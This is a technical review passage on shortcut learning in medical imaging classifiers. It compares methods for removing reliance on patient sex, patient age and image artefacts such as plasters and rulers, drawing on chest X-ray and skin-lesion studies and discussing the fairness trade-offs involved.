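On the original effusion test, where sex and disease have only their natural correlation, the best methods raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.88. The networks had become better at recognising effusions, whereas over-suppression would have made them worse. Under standard training, a network could classify 95% of its training images correctly from sex alone, so the training did little to make it learn what fluid around the lung looks like. Without rebalancing, however, maximum mean discrepancy scored below standard training on the original test, so it had weakened the network's ability to recognise the disease.

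Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with a dependence penalty. The drusen results support this, since rebalancing with a distance correlation penalty scored 0.98 with almost no variation between runs, while rebalancing alone scored 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.09. On effusion, the penalty made no measurable difference, with scores of 0.85 with it and 0.84 without it (standard deviations 0.04 and 0.05). Adding gradient reversal to rebalancing seems to have hurt performance, since the AUROC on the inverted test was 0.72 instead of 0.84.

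Training with rebalancing also took only 2 minutes on the X-rays, compared with 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing, 19 for gradient reversal and 52 for mutual information.

The 95% correlation is extreme for patient sex. Müller and Berens defend it by citing a COVID-19 collection in which almost all the infected patients came from one source, but that correlation was with the source of the films, not with sex. They also varied the strength of the correlation from 70% to 98%. Several methods improved on standard training at 70% to 85% for effusion, but only at around 90% for drusen.

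### How much information about sex remained

To find out what each method had removed, Müller and Berens tried to predict both labels from z<sub>1</sub>, the part meant only for effusion. For each X-ray in a balanced test set, they found the 30 X-rays with the most similar values of z<sub>1</sub> and took a majority vote of their labels. An accuracy of about 50% for sex means that z<sub>1</sub> contains no usable information about it. Gradient reversal doesn't split the representation, so its figures are for the whole representation.

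| Method | Accuracy for effusion | Accuracy for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68% | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 76% | 67% |
| Gradient reversal | 74% | 69% |
| Gradient reversal and rebalancing | 77% | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 71% | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 80% | 54% |
| Mutual information | 80% | 52% |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 80% | 50% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 71% | 82% |
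| Maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing | 73% | 60% |

After standard training, the part of the representation meant for effusion predicted the patient's sex better than it predicted effusion. Three methods removed almost all the information about sex and also had the highest accuracy for effusion.

Rebalancing and gradient reversal left nearly the same amount of information about sex (67% and 69%), but on the inverted test the rebalanced networks scored 0.84 and the gradient-reversal networks only 0.64. Results were similar for the drusen networks. After rebalancing, the filter was still detectable with 80% accuracy, but the inverted score was 0.90. The amount of information in a representation is evidently a poor guide to how much the classification head relies on it.

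The results for the maximum mean discrepancy networks for drusen are consistent with their two parts having become near copies. With rebalancing, z<sub>1</sub> predicted drusen with 85% accuracy and the filter with 96%, while z<sub>2</sub> predicted drusen with 80% accuracy and the filter with 96%. Müller and Berens suggest a different cause, that maximum mean discrepancy is sensitive to how the features are distributed.

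These tests can't rule out every kind of over-suppression. Each part of the representation had only two numbers, and with distance correlation and rebalancing the patients' values lay along a line, so the network was in effect using one. A single number can represent how likely an effusion is, but it can't separately record the effusion's size, side and whether the lung beneath has collapsed. Scoring the network on whether an effusion is present wouldn't show whether it had lost those details.

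### When the disease itself reveals the patient's sex

Distance correlation needed rebalancing because effusion and sex almost coincide in the biased training data. If a network recognised every effusion perfectly, its output would also predict the patient's sex correctly in 95% of cases, so a penalty on everything that predicts sex also penalises the correct diagnosis.

*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante et al., 2023) cites a theorem by Zhao and Gordon that quantifies this conflict. If a model's predictions carry no information about which of two groups a patient belongs to, the error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference in prevalence. In the biased training data, 95% of the men and 5% of the women had an effusion, a difference of 90 percentage points. A model whose predictions revealed nothing about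 sex would therefore have to misclassify, for example, 45% of the men and 45% of the women. After rebalancing, the prevalence is the same in both groups, so the conflict disappears.

This is consistent with the jump from 0.49 to 0.85 when Müller and Berens added rebalancing to distance correlation, but it doesn't explain why mutual information did equally well without rebalancing. The theorem applies only to complete removal, whereas a penalty only discourages dependence, so a network can still retain some dependence and make useful predictions.

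### Encoding an attribute without using it

A model encodes an attribute if someone can predict the attribute from the model's representation, and uses it if that information affects the model's diagnoses. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain how a model can encode an attribute without using it. For example, a representation might consist of two numbers, a and b, where the disease head calculates a + b and the sign of a − b reveals the patient's sex. A woman with the values 2 and 1 and a man with the values 1 and 2 would both get a disease score of 3, so the score wouldn't reveal their sex, although a new head could identify it from the representation.

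The usual test for whether a model encodes an attribute such as sex or age is to freeze the encoder, attach a new head and train that head to predict the attribute. Glocker and colleagues show that the head must succeed if the model uses the attribute in its original task, but that its success doesn't prove the model does so. They compare the procedure to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity but unknown specificity.

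Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured both quantities on 230,697 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They used six frozen foundation models and ten labels from radiology reports, such as oedema and pneumonia. To remove an attribute, they calculated how the representation varied with it on average and subtracted that variation. For sex, this erases the difference between the average representations of men and women. They then trained a new head to predict each label and recorded how far the AUROC fell.

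A simple classifier could identify sex from the original representations with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing sex from them lowered the AUROC for the ten labels by less than 0.001 on average. Removing age lowered it by 0.012. The difference seems to depend on how strongly each attribute is associated with the labels. Across 24 attributes, the strength of this association, measured by the odds ratio, accounted for about half the variation in the drop in AUROC.

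The method removes only linear differences. A small nonlinear network could still identify sex afterward with an AUROC of 0.97, so a more complex head might have used the remaining information. Kim and colleagues also studied only frozen encoders, and a hospital's model may come to depend more on sex if its encoder is trained on biased data, as in the effusion benchmark.

### Varying how strongly a network encodes age

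In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether a network uses age information, by changing how much of it the network encoded and observing whether its errors changed. They chose age because it is linked to the risk of many diseases, so some reliance on it may be legitimate. For the same reason, they defined a shortcut more narrowly than usual, as an effect of a patient attribute that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

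Brown and colleagues trained networks to detect one of three labels on NIH chest X-rays: effusion, atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) or any abnormality. A second head predicted age, and they multiplied its gradient by one of 25 values before it reached the encoder. Positive values made the encoder encode age more strongly, negative values reversed the gradient, and zero gave standard training. They trained five networks for each value, for a total of 125 per dataset.

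Age encoding was measured by freezing each encoder and training a new head to predict age. After standard training on effusion, the average error was 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The effusion networks had therefore encoded some information about age, although they were not trained to predict it.

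Brown and colleagues measured fairness with a metric called separation. They fitted one curve to show how the chance of a positive prediction changed with age among patients with the disease, and another among patients without it. Separation is the average steepness of the two curves, ignoring whether each rises or falls. A value of 0 means no steady change with age, and a value of 0.01 means the odds of a positive prediction change by about 10.5% per decade of life.

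They repeated the effusion experiment on two altered versions of the data. In one, they discarded some older patients without an effusion and some younger patients with one, which widened the age gap between the two groups. In the other, they matched the groups by age.

| Data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Average AUROC | Rank correlation of age error with separation |
|---|---|---|---|
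| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | About zero | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |

A negative correlation means that networks with less information about age were fairer. On the original data, reducing this information made the networks slightly fairer but lowered their overall performance. On the biased data, reversal roughly halved the separation and lowered performance only slightly, although the networks were still far from fair. Balancing the ages made the networks fairer than they were on the original data, without lowering AUROC. Age had become a more informative clue in the biased data, so the higher AUROC there doesn't mean that those networks were better at recognising fluid.

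Performance on the original data could have fallen because the encoder lost a legitimate indication of risk or because it lost signs of effusion that also vary with age. Only the second loss would impair its reading of the lungs, and we can't determine from the experiment which occurred.

The clearest evidence that encoding age differs from using it comes from a comparison between datasets. Brown and colleagues selected networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The average separation was 0.0016 (a difference of 1.6% per decade of age) for networks trained on balanced data and 0.0384 (47% per decade) for those trained on biased data.

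Brown and colleagues also tested a model for skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model encoded age strongly and missed more acne in older patients. Changing the amount of age information had no significant effect on fairness, so they concluded that the cause was probably something else, such as how acne looks at different ages or the quality of the labels. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between age encoding and fairness was −0.18 (P = 0.07), compared with −0.22 (P = 0.02) for effusion on the original data, where they concluded that there was a shortcut. A weak effect of age is possible in both cases.

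### Whether a model should be blind to age and sex

The main argument for removing sex and age is that a model that relies on them can misdiagnose patients who are unusual for their group. Brown and colleagues give the example of a man with breast cancer, whose tumour a model may miss in the image if it gives too much weight to his sex. They call this stereotyping, and it can occur even when the link between the attribute and the disease is biologically real. The strength of that link can also vary between hospitals.

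Petersen and colleagues argue against removal because some diseases are more common in one group. Breast cancer is far more common in women, so they argue that a classifier should return more positive results for women, and its representation will then inevitably carry information about sex. The theorem shows how removing such information would cause errors. Suppose that 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have a disease. A model whose predictions reveal nothing about age must flag the same share of both groups. If it flags 20%, then for every 100 patients in each group it misses at least 10 ill older patients and raises at least 10 false alarms among younger ones.

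Methods that match the groups separately for ill and healthy patients avoid this problem, but they are subject to the conflicts that Parikh and colleagues described. Petersen and colleagues add that a diagnosis may be harder in one group, for instance because breast tissue obscures part of the lung. The model should then be less confident about patients in that group, but an encoder that makes the groups look alike prevents this.

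Petersen and colleagues also see a possible advantage in encoding sex. A network that learns about sex only through the image can pick out the aspects of anatomy that matter for the diagnosis and represent them as matters of degree. It may work better for patients who don't fit the usual categories than a model given "male" or "female" as an input. They concede that this is an idealised picture.

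As a compromise, a developer could block only the undesirable routes by which sex influences an image. Birth sex affects torso shape, tissue distribution, organ size and how a disease presents, and the developer would have to decide which of these the model may use. Petersen and colleagues knew of no work that had done this for medical images. One reason is that it requires a complete and correct causal graph.

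The two positions are easier to reconcile once the task is clear. An effusion is visible on the X-ray, so a network that detects the fluid gains little from the patient's age, and matching the ages in Brown and colleagues' data did not reduce performance. When the image is ambiguous or the model must estimate the risk of future illness, age adds information that the image may not contain. A hospital can also account for each age group's base rate afterwards by recalibrating that group's scores.

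Removing a risk factor can worsen a model's predictions without making it fairer. When Kim and colleagues removed age together with heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), the average AUROC fell by 0.026, while the gaps in AUROC between the sexes and between age groups stayed the same.

### Fairness corrections at other hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether such corrections still work on data from other hospitals. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from the same Boston collection. The networks covered four labels, four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race) and six training methods, including gradient reversal. For diseases, they measured the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the share of cases the model missed. They tested the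 networks on other X-rays from Boston and on five outside datasets.

In the Boston data, networks with standard training had a gap of 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults in detecting an enlarged heart. Gradient reversal and group DRO closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. But calibration was worse on one label, "no finding", where the networks with the smallest fairness gaps between age groups tended to have the largest calibration gaps (a correlation of −0.85).

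A network's fairness in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. For effusion and age, the fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had only a weak positive one. *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift*, a shorter paper with similar findings, asks whether removing such shortcuts is beneficial at all.

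Yang and colleagues nevertheless found some evidence for removal. They compared ways of choosing a network when only the Boston data are available, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute. Choosing the network whose representation encoded the least about the attribute led to smaller fairness gaps outside Boston than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. Among the training methods, gradient reversal had the best average result. The P values for these comparisons are as low as 10<sup>−117</sup>, which is too low to come from 42 cases. They seem to come from 1,000 resampled averages, so they overstate the certainty.

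This result is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that removal left the gaps unchanged, but the two studies intervened at different points. Yang and colleagues changed how the encoder was trained, which can alter everything it learns, whereas Kim and colleagues subtracted an attribute from a representation the model had already learned. Yang and colleagues also limit their advice to attributes that don't cause the disease. When an attribute does cause it, they say the model's reliance on that attribute should match the true causal effect.

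Some of the gaps in error rates between patient groups have little to do with the encoder. Glocker and colleagues examined a network that wrongly labelled 25% of ill Black patients and 19% of ill White patients as having no finding. When they resampled the test set so that the racial groups had equal numbers and matched ages and disease rates, the figures became 21% and 20%, which showed that much of the apparent unfairness had come from the mix of patients in the test set.

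Moving a model to a new hospital can also create a new gap between men and women. Yang and colleagues describe a network trained on Stanford's CheXpert dataset that wrongly classified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston films, the rate of these errors rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women. No correction at Stanford could have targeted that gap, because it didn't exist there. Yang and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep monitoring how well a model in use performs for each group, and point out that the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't require developers to validate their models on outside data.

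## Plasters, skin markers and reflections in images of skin lesions

A patient's sex is hard to remove from a model's representation because it affects the whole image. A sticking plaster next to a mole should be easier to remove because it is a separate object with no bearing on the diagnosis. Researchers have tried to remove such objects from trained models by finding the direction in the representation that corresponds to the plaster and deleting the component along it. This works poorly when features of the lesion lie partly along the same direction.

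### Artefacts in the ISIC images

Most of this research uses ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 close-up photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. Each photograph belongs to one of eight classes, including melanoma, melanocytic naevus (an ordinary mole) and benign keratosis (a harmless growth). Many contain artefacts, visible things other than the skin and the lesion. The table combines findings from *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) and *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025).

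| Artefact | Diagnoses it accompanies |
|---|---|
| Coloured plaster | Moles only |
| Ink from a skin marker | Moles and benign keratoses |
| Reflection of a bright lamp | Mainly benign keratoses |
| Ruler | All classes, but networks used it as a sign of melanoma |

Plasters are the most dangerous of these artifacts. Moles are the largest class, and *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) points out that plasters appear only in images of moles. No melanoma in the training data has a plaster beside it, so a network that relies on plasters may classify a melanoma as harmless because a plaster is present.

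The evidence on skin markers is less consistent. Pahde and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that markers appear beside malignant lesions, but their own network used ink as a sign of benign keratosis. Developers can't assume that an artefact is associated with the same diagnosis in every dataset.

### Finding artefacts from a model's explanations

Pahde and colleagues' method can find the plasters without anyone knowing about them in advance. It starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's score for a class backwards through the layers, so that every neuron, and finally every pixel, receives a share called its relevance. If these shares reflect how the network works, photographs that it classified for an unusual reason will have an unusual pattern of relevance. A program groups photographs with similar patterns, and a person inspects the groups that lie apart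 from the rest.

Grouping the pixel heatmaps of a network's melanoma predictions revealed the black circle that a microscope leaves around some images, but not rulers, because they appear in a different place in each photograph. Pahde and colleagues did find a group for rulers when they used the relevance of neurons in a later layer and ignored position.

They also grouped the neurons. One outlying group responded to rulers and another to a bluish tint, which they counted as an artefact. But dermatologists regard a blue-white veil over a lesion as a sign of melanoma, so someone has to check whether the tint comes from the lesion or the camera. If it comes from the lesion, treating it as an artefact would lead the developer to delete a clinically relevant feature.

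The search can also miss a shortcut that is too common to stand out. When Pahde and colleagues added noise to half of the heart tracings with one diagnosis, the affected tracings formed a group that did not look like an outlier.

### Representing an artefact as a direction

A concept activation vector, or CAV, is a direction in the representation that points from images without a feature towards images with it. The simplest version, the pattern CAV, is the average representation of photographs with a plaster minus the average of those without one. Another version uses the weights of a linear classifier trained to detect plasters.

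A classifier's weights are good for detecting plasters but describe less reliably what a plaster adds to the representation, because they also adjust for other features that help separate the two sets. Bareeva and colleagues measured the difference by pasting artefacts into clean photographs, recording how the representation changed, and calculating the cosine between this change and each CAV. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

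Some CAVs are much more accurate than others. For plasters in a ResNet18 network, the average cosine was 0.41 for a pattern CAV and 0.22 for a classifier's weights when both were computed from the pasted images. With ordinary photographs, the figures fell to 0.17 and 0.16. For reflections in a VGG16 network, the pattern CAV from pasted images reached 0.92.

A CAV can also help with labelling. Pahde and colleagues scored each image by multiplying its representation by the CAV, then had a person check the unlabelled images with the highest scores. One contained ink so faint that annotators had missed it. Adding such images to the labelled set gives a better CAV, which can be used to find more of them.

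### Deleting the direction

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduced a way to use CAVs for correction, called Projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC. It changes an image's representation a into

a′ = a − v(v · (a − z))

where v is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and z is the average representation of images without the artefact. The product v · (a − z) measures how far the image lies from the average clean image along the artefact direction. Subtracting that amount gives every image the same position along v. The classification head then makes its prediction from a′, with its weights unchanged.

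A two-dimensional example shows how this affects the lesion. Let the plaster direction be v = (1, 0), and let a texture that indicates melanoma have the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between them is 0.6. For simplicity, let z be (0, 0).

| Photograph | Before | After | Texture signal before | Texture signal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture, no plaster | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.64 |
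| Plaster, no texture | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |
| Both | (1.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | 1.60 | 0.64 |

The texture signal is u · a before the correction and u · a′ after it. P-ClArC removes the effect of the plaster, but it also reduces the texture signal of the photograph in the first row, which never contained a plaster, to 64% of its original value. In general, the remaining share is 1 − c², where c is the cosine between the two directions.

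Changing z does not solve this. If the average clean image has half the texture, so that z = (0.3, 0.4), clean photographs with and without the texture score 0.82 and 0.18 after the correction, so the gap is still 0.64 instead of 1.

Whether the loss changes a diagnosis depends on the head. If the head predicts melanoma when the texture signal exceeds 0.8, it will now miss the clean case. The second coordinate alone still shows how much texture is present, so a retrained head could use it. P-ClArC avoids retraining, but it leaves the head with weights suited to the old representation.

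By the same geometry, an inaccurate CAV leaves part of the artefact's effect in place. If the cosine between the CAV and the artefact's actual effect is c, the correction leaves √(1 − c²) of that effect's length. About 91% would remain for the plasters in ResNet18, where the cosine is 0.41, and about 39% for the reflections in VGG16, where it is 0.92.

### How much artefacts and lesions overlap

P-ClArC assumes that every other feature is perpendicular to the artefact direction. If so, clean photographs should all have the same position along that direction. Bareeva and colleagues tested this on 500 clean ISIC photographs, using the CAV for reflections in ResNet18, and found that their positions varied considerably. The photographs furthest along the direction showed pale skin or white patches, which somewhat resemble reflections and may matter for the diagnosis. The artefact directions also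 overlapped with the average directions of the diagnoses.

They found stronger overlap in computer-generated pictures of birds, where they used ten background objects as shortcuts. The largest cosine between an object and a bird class was 0.90, at which only 19% of a signal would remain. When they deleted all ten directions from a VGG16 network, its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 91.8% to 4.6%, below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing among the ten classes.

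### Correcting only when something triggers it

Bareeva and colleagues proposed a reactive version, R-ClArC, that leaves most clean images alone. The network processes each image as usual. If a trigger indicates that an artefact may have influenced the result, the program deletes that artefact's direction and reruns the rest of the network.

They tested two triggers. The class trigger depends on the predicted diagnosis. If the model predicts "mole", the program deletes the directions for plasters and ink, and if it predicts "benign keratosis", the program deletes the directions for ink and reflections. The artefact trigger uses a linear classifier to detect each artefact in the representation. They also tested requiring both conditions.

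The table gives accuracy on clean ISIC photographs, followed by accuracy on photographs into which they had pasted a reflection.

| Correction | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% / 50.1% | 79.5% / 20.1% | 85.3% / 57.9% |
| Every image (P-ClArC) | 61.0% / 45.1% | 63.8% / 56.8% | 51.5% / 51.7% |
| Class trigger | 83.3% / 59.5% | 78.2% / 47.7% | 78.6% / 65.7% |
| Artefact trigger | 83.0% / 46.2% | 79.2% / 27.6% | 83.5% / 59.8% |
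| Both triggers | 83.0% / 50.3% | 79.2% / 27.4% | 84.4% / 63.0% |

Correcting every image lowered performance on clean photographs by 16 to 34 percentage points. On photographs with a reflection, it helped only VGG16, the network with the most accurate CAV for reflections.

The damage to EfficientNet was worse than its accuracy suggests. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and here seems to weight each diagnosis equally, fell from 82.0% to 8.5% on clean photographs. A model that gave every image the same diagnosis and was right 51.5% of the time would also have an average F1 of 8.5% over eight classes. The corrected network therefore probably classified nearly every lesion, including melanomas, as a mole.

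Both triggers prevented most of this damage. The class trigger performed best on photographs with reflections for two of the three networks, and only this version of R-ClArC clearly improved ResNet18.

Bareeva and colleagues also measured the share of relevance that fell on the reflection. In VGG16, it dropped from 46.3% to 21.1% when they corrected every image and to 27.2% with the class trigger. In ResNet18, it dropped only from 23.9% to about 19% with either method. They acknowledge that deleting a single direction may not be enough to stop a network from using an artefact.

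Results on naturally occurring artefacts are harder to interpret. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only 56 such photographs. Accuracy on these changed little for ResNet18 and VGG16, but for EfficientNet it fell from 83.9% to about 60% with every correction. Natural artefacts usually appear alongside the diagnosis they indicate, so some of this fall may come from removing a shortcut that often gave the right answer.

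### When the trigger is wrong

If the trigger misses a plaster beside a melanoma, the network makes its original prediction, which can still rely on the shortcut. If the trigger detects a plaster that isn't there, the mitigation removes part of the lesion signal from a clean image for no benefit. The first error is more dangerous when the network associates the artefact with a harmless diagnosis.

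In VGG16, the artefact trigger reduced the relevance on pasted reflections only 31% as much as correcting every image did, and raised accuracy only 20% as much. The simplest explanation is that the trigger missed most of the reflections, though correcting every image may also have deleted the directions for plasters and ink.

The reflection detector had been right for 93.4% of held-out images, but the data contained up to five clean images for each one with an artefact. At that ratio, labelling every image as clean would be right 83% of the time. The pasted reflections may also have differed from the natural ones in the detector's training data in ways that affected its predictions.

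The class trigger doesn't need a detector, but it alters the representation of every lesion that the network classifies as a mole, with or without a plaster. This probably explains why it lowered EfficientNet's performance on clean photographs by 6.7 points. The trigger also does nothing when an artefact pushes the network towards a diagnosis that nobody has linked to that artefact.

In the two-dimensional example, the photograph with both the plaster and the texture ends up with a texture signal of 0.64, the same as the clean one. Even with a perfect trigger, R-ClArC leaves the clean photograph unchanged but still removes part of the evidence for melanoma when the melanoma is beside a plaster.

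### Making the directions perpendicular

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, tried to correct the directions themselves. CAVs for features that often occur together tend to point the same way, because images with one feature also tend to have the other. Erogullari and colleagues therefore compute all the CAVs jointly, with a penalty on the cosines between them:

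loss = CAV error + α · ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is one CAV, and I is the identity matrix, so the penalty is zero when every CAV has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. A moderate α made the CAVs perpendicular and barely reduced their ability to detect the features, but a very large α made them useless.

They tested this on photographs of celebrities' faces. A timestamp appeared on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and a white box often accompanied it. P-ClArC with an ordinary CAV for the timestamp improved accuracy slightly on pictures with a timestamp but reduced it considerably on clean ones. The perpendicular CAV gave good accuracy on both.

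The method could help with skin lesions if the plaster and texture directions overlap only in the estimates. If the network itself represents plasters and texture along overlapping directions, the method creates a different error. In the two-dimensional example, deleting the direction perpendicular to the texture, (0.8, −0.6), preserves the texture completely but turns a plaster at (1, 0) into (0.36, 0.48), which is identical to a texture of strength 0.6. The head would then mistake the plaster for a sign of melanoma.

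Bareeva and colleagues found overlap even though they had computed their CAVs from the same photographs with and without a pasted artefact. Co-occurrence in the data can't explain it, so at least some of the overlap probably comes from the network. The penalty also protects only features that somebody has labelled. The face photographs came with labels for 40 attributes, but for skin lesions, experts would have to label every texture and colour worth keeping.

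### Comparison with methods that retrain the network

Pahde and colleagues compared P-ClArC and its reactive version with two methods that continue training the network. "Right for the right reasons", or RRR, penalises the network if changes to pixels inside the artefact would affect its prediction, so it needs an outline of the artefact in each image. RR-ClArC uses a CAV instead of an outline, and its penalty is the square of

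∇f(a) · v

which is the rate at which the network's output f changes as the representation moves along the artefact direction. Unlike P-ClArC, it lets the network adjust its other weights and learn to use the lesion instead.

For the ISIC comparison, the researchers added a black microscope circle to 20% of the melanoma images in the training data, then measured accuracy on clean test images and on test images that all had the circle. The preprint *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reports the results for VGG16 and the vision transformer, a newer type of network.

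| Method | VGG16, clean / circle | ResNet50, clean / circle | Vision transformer, clean / circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.81 / 0.27 |
| RRR with exact outlines | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.59 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.81 / 0.31 |
| P-ClArC | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.81 / 0.30 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.84 / 0.59 | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.81 / 0.30 |

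A method that retrained the network always did best on images with the circle, but which method varied. P-ClArC halved VGG16's accuracy on clean images, and the reactive version avoided almost all of that loss. But on images with the circle, the two versions scored about the same and remained well below the accuracy on clean images. The comparison can't show how much of this gap comes from continued reliance on the circle and how much from lost lesion signal.

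RR-ClArC reduced the vision transformer's measured sensitivity along the CAV from 1.47 to 0.00, but accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 0.27 to 0.31. The network must still have been using the circle through other directions, so zero sensitivity along the targeted direction does not show that a correction has worked.

RRR doesn't always need hand-drawn outlines. For VGG16, outlines that a program derived from the CAV also gave an accuracy of 0.73 on images with the circle. But no outline can capture an artefact that covers the whole image, so when Pahde and colleagues brightened 10% of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart, they could use only the methods based on CAVs. RR-ClArC raised ResNet50's accuracy on brightened X-rays from 0.44 to 0.79 without reducing it on ordinary ones. P-ClArC raised it to 0.76 but reduced accuracy on ordinary X-rays from 0.81 to 0.72.

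P-ClArC does not always cause this kind of damage. The added noise had made a network wrongly detect an enlarged left ventricle in 43% of heart tracings without one. P-ClArC reduced this to 2% and left accuracy on clean tracings at 0.96.

### Sparse autoencoders for models that cannot be retrained

Pahde and colleagues suggested that sparse autoencoders might separate artefacts from valid features better than CAVs do. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on plasters. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a representation into a longer list of numbers, most of them close to zero, and reconstructs the original from that list. Because only a few of the numbers are far from zero for any image, each is more likely to represent a single feature.

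The classifier itself stays frozen, and the correction has four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on the classifier's representations of the training images. Its loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of its units.
2. For a small set of images with known plasters, calculate the correlation between each unit's activity and the presence of a plaster.
3. Set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero.
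4. Reconstruct the representation and pass it to the original classification head.

In their ISIC data, 50% of the benign lesions and 0.5% of the malignant ones had a plaster. The table gives ResNet50's accuracy in the worst of the four groups, which was malignant lesions with a plaster for the uncorrected network. It also includes Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which trains a new head on balanced data, for comparison.

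| Labelled images per group | No correction | DFR | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% |
| 50 | 33.5% | 30.3% | 74.8% |
| 100 | 33.5% | 58.4% | 74.6% |
| 200 | 33.5% | 73.0% | 74.8% |

The autoencoder's advantage is largest when labels are scarce. It also reached 74.3% with 25 labelled images from each of only two groups, benign lesions with and without a plaster. This is useful because malignant lesions with a plaster are the hardest to find. Using lesions with a single diagnosis also prevents the program from deleting a unit just because it responds to signs of benign disease, which would otherwise correlate with plasters.

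The results were weaker for AlexNet, an older network. With 200 labels per group, the autoencoder raised AlexNet's worst-group accuracy from 38.6% to 58.9%, while DFR reached 66.1%. Ahsan and colleagues suggest that the method works best when particular units clearly represent the shortcut.

Some evidence suggests that the correction preserved the signs of disease. With 25 labels per group, ResNet50's mean accuracy rose from 71.6% to 83.0%. Each group had 100 test images, so the gain for malignant lesions with a plaster accounts for at least nine-tenths of that rise. Combined accuracy in the other three groups did not fall, although one may have lost accuracy while another gained. A score of 75% on 100 images has a standard error of about four percentage points.

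Accuracy stayed roughly level until Ahsan and colleagues had switched off more than 70% of the units. They interpret this as a stable separation between shortcuts and real features, but it also means that a network can lose most of these units and still distinguish benign from malignant lesions. A test with only two diagnoses would not reveal the loss of finer details, such as those that separate a melanoma from another skin cancer.

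## Learning the disease from a small clean dataset

A developer can supply examples of the right features, instead of looking for something to suppress, by training a network on images in which the shortcut gives no information about the diagnosis. This clean dataset can be small because the network trained on it serves only as a starting point or a guide for training on the larger, biased dataset. But that network can't provide guidance on signs of disease that are missing from the clean images.

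### Reusing a network trained to recognise pneumonia

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) tested an early version of this approach on diagnosing heart failure in 1,296 hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. They selected the training patients so that heart failure coincided perfectly with being 63 or older, which let a network fit the data by recognising age alone. Age is a real risk factor for heart failure, but the two were uncorrelated in the test set of 111 patients.

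Their method has three steps:

1. Train a DenseNet-121 to predict the 14 labels of two large public X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert.
2. Continue training the whole network to recognise pneumonia in the hospital's own patients, using data in which pneumonia and age are uncorrelated.
3. Freeze the encoder and train a new classification head to recognise heart failure in the skewed data.

This is the reverse of Deep Feature Reweighting, which trains the encoder on biased data and the head on balanced data. Jabbour and colleagues reasoned that clinicians also reuse features, such as fluid in the lungs, for different diagnoses. The table shows how well each network's scores identified heart failure and how well they separated older patients from younger ones. A network that ignored age would score about 0.5 in the last column.

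| Training | AUROC for heart failure (95% interval) | AUROC for age |
|---|---|---|
| All layers on the skewed data | 0.66 (0.54–0.77) | 0.81 |
| Public X-rays, then all layers on the skewed data | 0.71 (0.59–0.82) | 0.79 |
| Public X-rays, then only the head on the skewed data | 0.78 (0.67–0.87) | 0.77 |
| Public X-rays, pneumonia, then only the head on the skewed data | 0.84 (0.73–0.92) | 0.73 |

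The full method raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, a significant difference in a paired comparison. The clean pneumonia data account for only about a third of the rise, and pretraining on public X-rays and freezing the encoder account for the rest. Part of the improvement may have little to do with age and come from better features in general, because Jabbour and colleagues found no significant difference for age in this hospital (P = 0.20) when they compared skewed training data with unskewed data of similar size.

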